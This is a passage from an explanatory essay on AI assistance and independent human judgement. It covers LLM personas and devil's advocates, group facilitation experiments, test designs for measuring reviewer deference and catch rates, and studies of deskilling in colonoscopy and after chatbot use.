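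The personas made the ideas more varied. On a scale where 100 means identical, the average similarity was 82.9 between ideas from different personas and 87.4 between ideas from the same persona. Thirty ideas generated with an ordinary request in the style of the original experiment scored 91.0.

As in the original experiment, people then wrote stories with access to no ideas, one idea or up to five, but this time the ideas were drawn at random from the pool of 300. Wan and Kalman analysed 97 stories and found no significant difference in similarity between the groups. Stories written with access to one idea were 0.49 points less alike than unaided ones, whereas Doshi and Hauser had found such stories 0.87 points more alike.

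Wan and Kalman did not find an effect in 97 stories. Their result implies a 95% interval from about −1.4 to 0.5 points for access to one idea, which excludes the earlier increase of 0.87, so the personas probably prevented some of the narrowing. A smaller increase remains possible. Failing to find an effect in so few stories is normally weak evidence that there isn't one, and Wan and Kalman put their chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed at 55%.

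No group in the new experiment received ordinary, unvaried ideas, so the researchers had to compare their results with an earlier experiment run by other people. A larger sample wouldn't fix this weakness. One of their analyses suggested that access to one idea made stories more varied than those written unaided, but a more cautious analysis of the same stories did not confirm this.

Personas are less promising for judgements with a right answer. If the complaints office asked one model to label the tablets complaint as ten different characters, some might choose "Safety". That would show that the prompt can change the label, but all ten answers would still come from one model with one set of blind spots. Chappidi and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether giving a model a persona improves its performance. Unless the office has checked the personas against past cases, differences between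 their answers may be no more informative than differences caused by reviewers' tiredness.

### Objections instead of verdicts

A model can also challenge an answer. In many organisations, a person plays devil's advocate by arguing against the view the group favours, so that members have to defend it. The known weaknesses of this role are that people are less persuasive when they don't believe what they are arguing, and that they may worry about how colleagues will treat them. The second weakness doesn't apply to a model, because it has no standing in the group to lose.

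Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tried four versions of a devil's advocate based on GPT-3.5. Groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each member first made a prediction alone, then saw a prediction from a separate AI system and discussed the case before giving a final answer. The devil's advocate argued against either the AI system's prediction or the group's majority, and it either asked a few questions at the start or took part throughout.

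The researchers deliberately trained the AI system on data that excluded Black defendants with few previous offences. It was right 66% of the time overall but only 48% of the time for those defendants, so a group that could recognise the system's weakness would have done better.

Only the version that argued against the AI system's predictions and responded to members throughout the discussion significantly improved how appropriately groups relied on the system. Arguing against the majority made no significant difference. That version helped mainly on cases like those in the system's training data, not on those where the system was weakest and groups most needed protection.

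The groups with the most effective devil's advocate performed best but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. Like the radiologists' opinions of the explanation formats, this is a reason not to choose a design by user satisfaction. In practice, people may also switch off a tool that makes them feel less competent.

A devil's advocate that objects to every answer doesn't show which ones are wrong. Suppose it challenges all 1,000 labels in the complaints office, 50 of which are wrong, and reviewers correct 30 of those as a result. If they also changed more than 30 of the 950 correct labels, or about 3%, the objections would add more errors than they removed. Objections therefore make more sense for cases that another check has marked as doubtful, or where a missed error would be serious enough to justify some false alarms.

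### Helping a group to hear its members

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) used objections as one part of a broader design. They asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates. Everyone saw some facts about each candidate, but each member also had facts the others lacked. The members' separate information pointed to different candidates, so they could identify the best one only by sharing what they knew.

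After each new message, GPT-5 rated how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for an alternative. If the highest-rated option scored above 70 out of 100, the model wrote that kind of message. In some groups everyone saw its messages, and in others each member had a private assistant. The model was not given the facts about the candidates or told which one was best, so it couldn't anchor the group on a verdict of its own.

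Without the model, all three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (33%). With a shared assistant, they did so in 26 of 46 (57%), and the result was the same with private assistants. This is a large improvement, but the three kinds of message were tested together, so the experiment can't show that the objections contributed to it. Summaries reached nearly everyone and may explain most of the gain.

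The measure also counted a group as wrong if only two members chose the right candidate. Groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously, and their members sent almost 60% more messages agreeing with a choice. Some of the improvement may therefore come from members going along with a majority that was already right. More agreement was a good sign in this task, because members started with different facts and there was one right answer. In a discussion of the impatient doctor, where the two labels reflect two sides of the complaint, the same push towards consensus could hide something the clinic needs to know.

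Some facts about the best candidate were known to only one group member at the start. Groups with the shared assistant mentioned more of these facts, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7 in groups without the model. This is a more direct sign that people contributed their own knowledge. Groups with private assistants averaged 1.9, which was not significantly higher than in groups without the model.

Junior staff may stay silent even when they know something important. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested an AI devil's advocate in groups with unequal power. A junior member said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing, but participants described its influence on decisions as subtle, and one doubted that it was worth the mental effort. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a system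 that lets the person in the minority privately send an argument to the model, which includes it in its own contribution without revealing the source. This protects the junior member, but colleagues may take a sincere argument less seriously if they think a machine is only playing a role.

A question is milder than an objection. If a question replaces the label, as in the check on medicines before closing a complaint, the reviewer has no category to accept. Questions can still steer people, since asking only about waiting times would draw attention away from the tablets. The office could reduce this risk by writing a few fixed questions itself and adding the model's to them. In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, opening questions that challenged the AI system only slightly reduced groups' tendency to reject its good advice, so questions shouldn't be the main safeguard.

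### What developers say they want

Developers have also stated how they want their models to treat users' judgement. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, asks Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on it, offer balanced perspectives and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. One reason it gives is the risk of homogenising views, since Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, has listed human agency among its five main values since October 2026.

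These are statements of intent, and none of the experiments above compared models trained with and without them. The essay experiment comes closest to a test, because its single assistants were models from these two companies, instructed to offer suggestions, not solutions. Writers' ideas still became slightly more alike. The experiment predates OpenAI's October revision and included no model trained to other aims for comparison, so the guidance may have reduced the effect without removing it.

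A developer's guidance also can't determine how an organisation displays the answer. If the clinic's software prompts the model for one category and puts it beside an "accept" button, even a model that follows the guidance will usually supply one category, and the reviewer won't see the balanced perspective it might have offered in a conversation.

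## How can one test whether a workflow keeps human judgement independent?

Organisations that use a model usually track how often reviewers approve its answers and how often the final answers are right, but neither number measures whether the reviewers still judge for themselves. Suppose a model labels 1,000 complaints and gets 950 right. A reviewer who accepts every label without checking is right 95% of the time, which is better than the 94% scored by a colleague who corrects 30 of the 50 mistakes but also changes 40 correct labels.

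The colleague's checking helps only when the model gets worse. If a new kind of complaint lowers the model's accuracy to 80% and both people keep working as before, the first reviewer's accuracy falls to 80% and the colleague's to about 89%. The office would want to know about this difference before the model's accuracy drops.

### A test for the complaints office

Suppose ten reviewers handle about 2,000 complaints over a few months. In their ordinary workflow, they record a category, see the model's suggestion and then make a final decision. The office could build four checks into this work.

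| What the office does | What it can then calculate |
|---|---|
| Locks each first answer before the suggestion appears | How often reviewers switch to a right suggestion, and how often to a wrong one |
| Hides the suggestion on 400 complaints chosen at random | Unaided accuracy, and the overlap between human and model errors |
| Plants 40 wrong suggestions | The catch rate |
| Gives 60 complaints to six reviewers each, three with the suggestion and three without | The spread of judgements with and without the model |

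The office also needs trusted labels, which experienced staff could assign without seeing the reviewers' or the model's answers. They should label a random sample of complaints as well as the disputed ones, because the reviewers and the model may make the same mistake.

The two switching rates, like the acceptance rates for right and wrong suggestions, are useful only together. If both are 60%, reviewers are deferring to the model, and if both are 5%, they are ignoring it.

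On the 400 complaints without a visible suggestion, the software still runs the model and stores its answer. Suppose the model is wrong on 40 of them, and the reviewers are wrong on 16 of those 40 but on only 44 of the other 360. Their error rate is then 40% on the complaints the model gets wrong and 12% on the rest. They can't have copied the model, so the same complaints must be hard for both, and the reviewers are a weaker check on the model than their overall accuracy of 85% suggests.

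The planted errors must not reach a patient's file. The office could attach wrong suggestions to old complaints with settled labels and mix these complaints into the queue, while the software sends the answers to a test file. Staff should know that the office does this, but not which complaints it has chosen.

To measure the spread of judgements, the office can count how often two reviewers put the same complaint in different categories. If 30% of pairs disagree without the model's suggestion and 15% disagree with it, the suggestion has halved the disagreement. The office can then use the trusted labels to help judge whether the suggestion removed mistakes or reasonable alternative readings.

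### When reviewers see the suggestion first

When an office shows reviewers the suggestion from the start, asking them to answer before seeing it would change the workflow under test. The office can still learn a good deal by hiding the suggestion at random. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes a calculation for this. It uses the term "yielding" for decisions in which a person would have disagreed with the algorithm when working alone but agrees after seeing its answer.

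Suppose reviewers decide whether complaints are urgent. They agree with the model on 75% of complaints when its answer is hidden and on 90% when they can see it, so they switch to its answer on about 15 in every 100. Their accuracy rises from 80% to 83%. With only two possible answers, each switch either corrects a mistake or creates one, so 9 of the 15 must have been corrections and 6 new mistakes.

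This modest gain can occur even if the reviewers cannot tell the model's good answers from its bad ones. Suppose the model is right 85% of the time. Working alone, the reviewers would then have wrongly disagreed with it on 15 complaints in every 100 and rightly disagreed on 10. They therefore yielded to 9 of 15 right answers and 6 of 10 wrong ones, which is 60% in both cases. Accuracy rose only because the model was more accurate than the reviewers.

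The calculation assumes that no reviewer rejects a suggestion they would have agreed with unaided. The assumption would fail for a reviewer who distrusts the model enough to contradict it on principle.

### How few errors a test contains

Forty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the reviewers' catch rate. If they catch 20, the estimate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 34% to 66%. Even if they catch all 40, the true miss rate could be as high as 9%. These intervals treat the 40 results as independent, and the real uncertainty is larger if a few careless reviewers account for most of the misses.

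The results can't be used to judge individual reviewers, because each of the ten sees only four planted errors. A reviewer who catches all four could still have a true catch rate of only 40%.

Comparing two workflows takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70%, the office would need about 90 planted errors in each workflow. If it plants errors in 2% of complaints, it would need about 4,500 complaints per workflow. Planting them in 10% would cut this to about 900, but reviewers who see errors that often may become more alert than in normal work. A small office would do better to keep the planting rate low and combine its results over a year or more.

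### What a single session misses

How a reviewer works with a model at first may not predict how they work with it after long use. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 51 (19%) examined how the effect changed with repeated use or whether it lasted after the help stopped. In the median trial, each person made 28 decisions. An AI tool searched for and screened the trials, and one researcher corrected the data it extracted, so the exact count may be slightly off, but the gap in the research is large.

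They define four effects that a longer trial should separate. The table gives invented accuracy figures for reviewers with different histories, all measured in the same month.

| History | Accuracy in month six |
|---|---|
| Has never had suggestions | 80% |
| Gets suggestions for the first time this month | 88% |
| Has had suggestions all along | 84% |
| Had suggestions until this month, now works without | 76% |

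The immediate effect is the gain from seeing suggestions for the first time, here 8 points. The habituation effect is the change from getting used to them, here a loss of 4 points (84 − 88). The global effect, which most trials try to measure, is the sum of the two, here a gain of 4 points. The skilling effect is the difference in unaided work between long-term users and people who never had the tool. Here it is −4 points, which would be evidence of deskilling.

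Reporting only the global effect would make this tool look helpful and hide both losses. The habituation effect, a shrinking benefit, could mean that reviewers have begun to accept everything or that they have begun to ignore the tool. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. The switching rates would also help, since both would rise in the first case and fall in the second.

A proposed "stepped double wedge" design aims to estimate all four effects. Some people always have the tool, some never do, some start at different times, and others stop at different times. Over six months this makes 12 patterns, so ten reviewers are too few to put even one person in each. In simulations where people grew steadily more inclined to agree with the tool, the design needed more than about 175 people to estimate the global effect better than a simpler design if long use raised agreement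 by 20 points. If long use raised agreement by 5 points, it needed more than about 3,700.

The simpler design randomizes whether each case shows the suggestion. This biases the estimate, because people who see suggestions on only some cases get less used to them than they would in normal use. If the tool is right 90% of the time and long use raises agreement by 10 points, then by Wang and Baiocchi's formula for growing automation bias, showing suggestions on half the cases eventually understates the global effect by 4 points. Showing them on 80%, as in the test above, reduces the bias to 1.6 points.

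Their formal results cover yes-or-no decisions and an algorithm that stays fixed, which excludes chatbots that write free text and adapt to the user. Software that uses one fixed version of a language model to suggest "urgent" or "not urgent" comes closer to meeting these conditions.

The case-by-case design can't measure loss of skill, since the unaided answers come from people who use the model the rest of the time. To measure that loss, the office needs unaided results from before it introduced the model, or from reviewers who have never used it.

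### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from a before-and-after comparison involving an AI tool that was not a language model. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date.

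The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but loss of skill is not the only other possible explanation. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed at the same time. The number of examinations, including AI-assisted ones, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous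 growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time. The study had no data on how long they spent inspecting each bowel, so it can't test this. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

Another result suggests that more than unaided skill changed. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. If only unaided skill had suffered, one would expect the AI to bring detection back to at least its old level. Different patients or busier days could have lowered detection both with and without the AI. The drop with the AI on could also be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues interpret the figures differently, suggesting that AI looks good in randomised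 trials partly because doctors in the comparison group have become worse without it.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to other parts, which does harm only if they later need the old skill. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own study as hypothesis-generating.

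A later trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured the share of patients in whom they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. For less experienced doctors, they were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and only the rise while the AI was in use was statistically significant.

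The two studies may both be right, because Pedersen and colleagues measured unaided work after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A lapse in attention could disappear once people know that no help is coming. The Norwegian trial also can't exclude a moderate loss, since its interval for experienced doctors runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. The less experienced doctors had 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

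The effect on trainees is even less certain. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI went on to perform better, but the study included only six doctors.

### Minutes and months with a chatbot

Experiments with language models have shown similar warning signs over shorter periods. In the largest experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 585 people worked on fractions. Some could use GPT-5 for 11 problems, then lost it without warning. They got 71% of the next three problems right, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone from the start. In a smaller experiment on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%, and those who had lost the assistant also skipped more questions.

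Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the Polish study, but it doesn't show that anyone lost a skill. The people without GPT-5 had just practised on 11 problems, so those with it may only have lacked that practice. Pay didn't depend on right answers either, so some may not have tried once the help was gone. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts or builds up.

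*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month. Each session used human-first order. People judged whether news items were real or fake before discussing them with a chatbot, and could then revise their answers. Afterwards they judged new items alone. Their accuracy on these was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start.

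This suggests that giving an answer first is not enough to keep people competent. However, their unaided accuracy at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, did not change significantly, and a lasting loss of skill should have lowered it. Tiredness after a long conversation might explain the difference. Since everyone used the chatbot, the study can't show how people would have done without it.

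### Procedures that need competent people

Human-first order and the hybrid confirmation tree both assume that people can judge a case unaided. In the earlier example, people were right 70% of the time, the model 80% and the tree 82.6%. If people's accuracy fell to 64%, the tree's would fall to 77.8%, and it would stop 41% of the model's mistakes instead of 49%. With this model and independent errors, the tree is less accurate than the model alone once people are right less than two-thirds of the time.

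These procedures may also help preserve the skill they depend on, because reviewers who judge every case they receive get much more practice than those who only approve suggestions. This expectation is reasonable, but none of these studies tested it by comparing the two arrangements over months. Hiding the model's answer at work also can't protect people who use a chatbot for similar judgements elsewhere.

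van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off. The 400 complaints without suggestions would serve both purposes. They would not give an early warning, though. If unaided accuracy is about 80%, the difference between two rounds of 400 has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, and reliably detecting a fall to 75% would take about 1,100 complaints in each round. An office that is about to introduce a model should therefore collect as many unaided judgements as it can beforehand, because it can't recreate that baseline once its reviewers have grown used to the suggestions.
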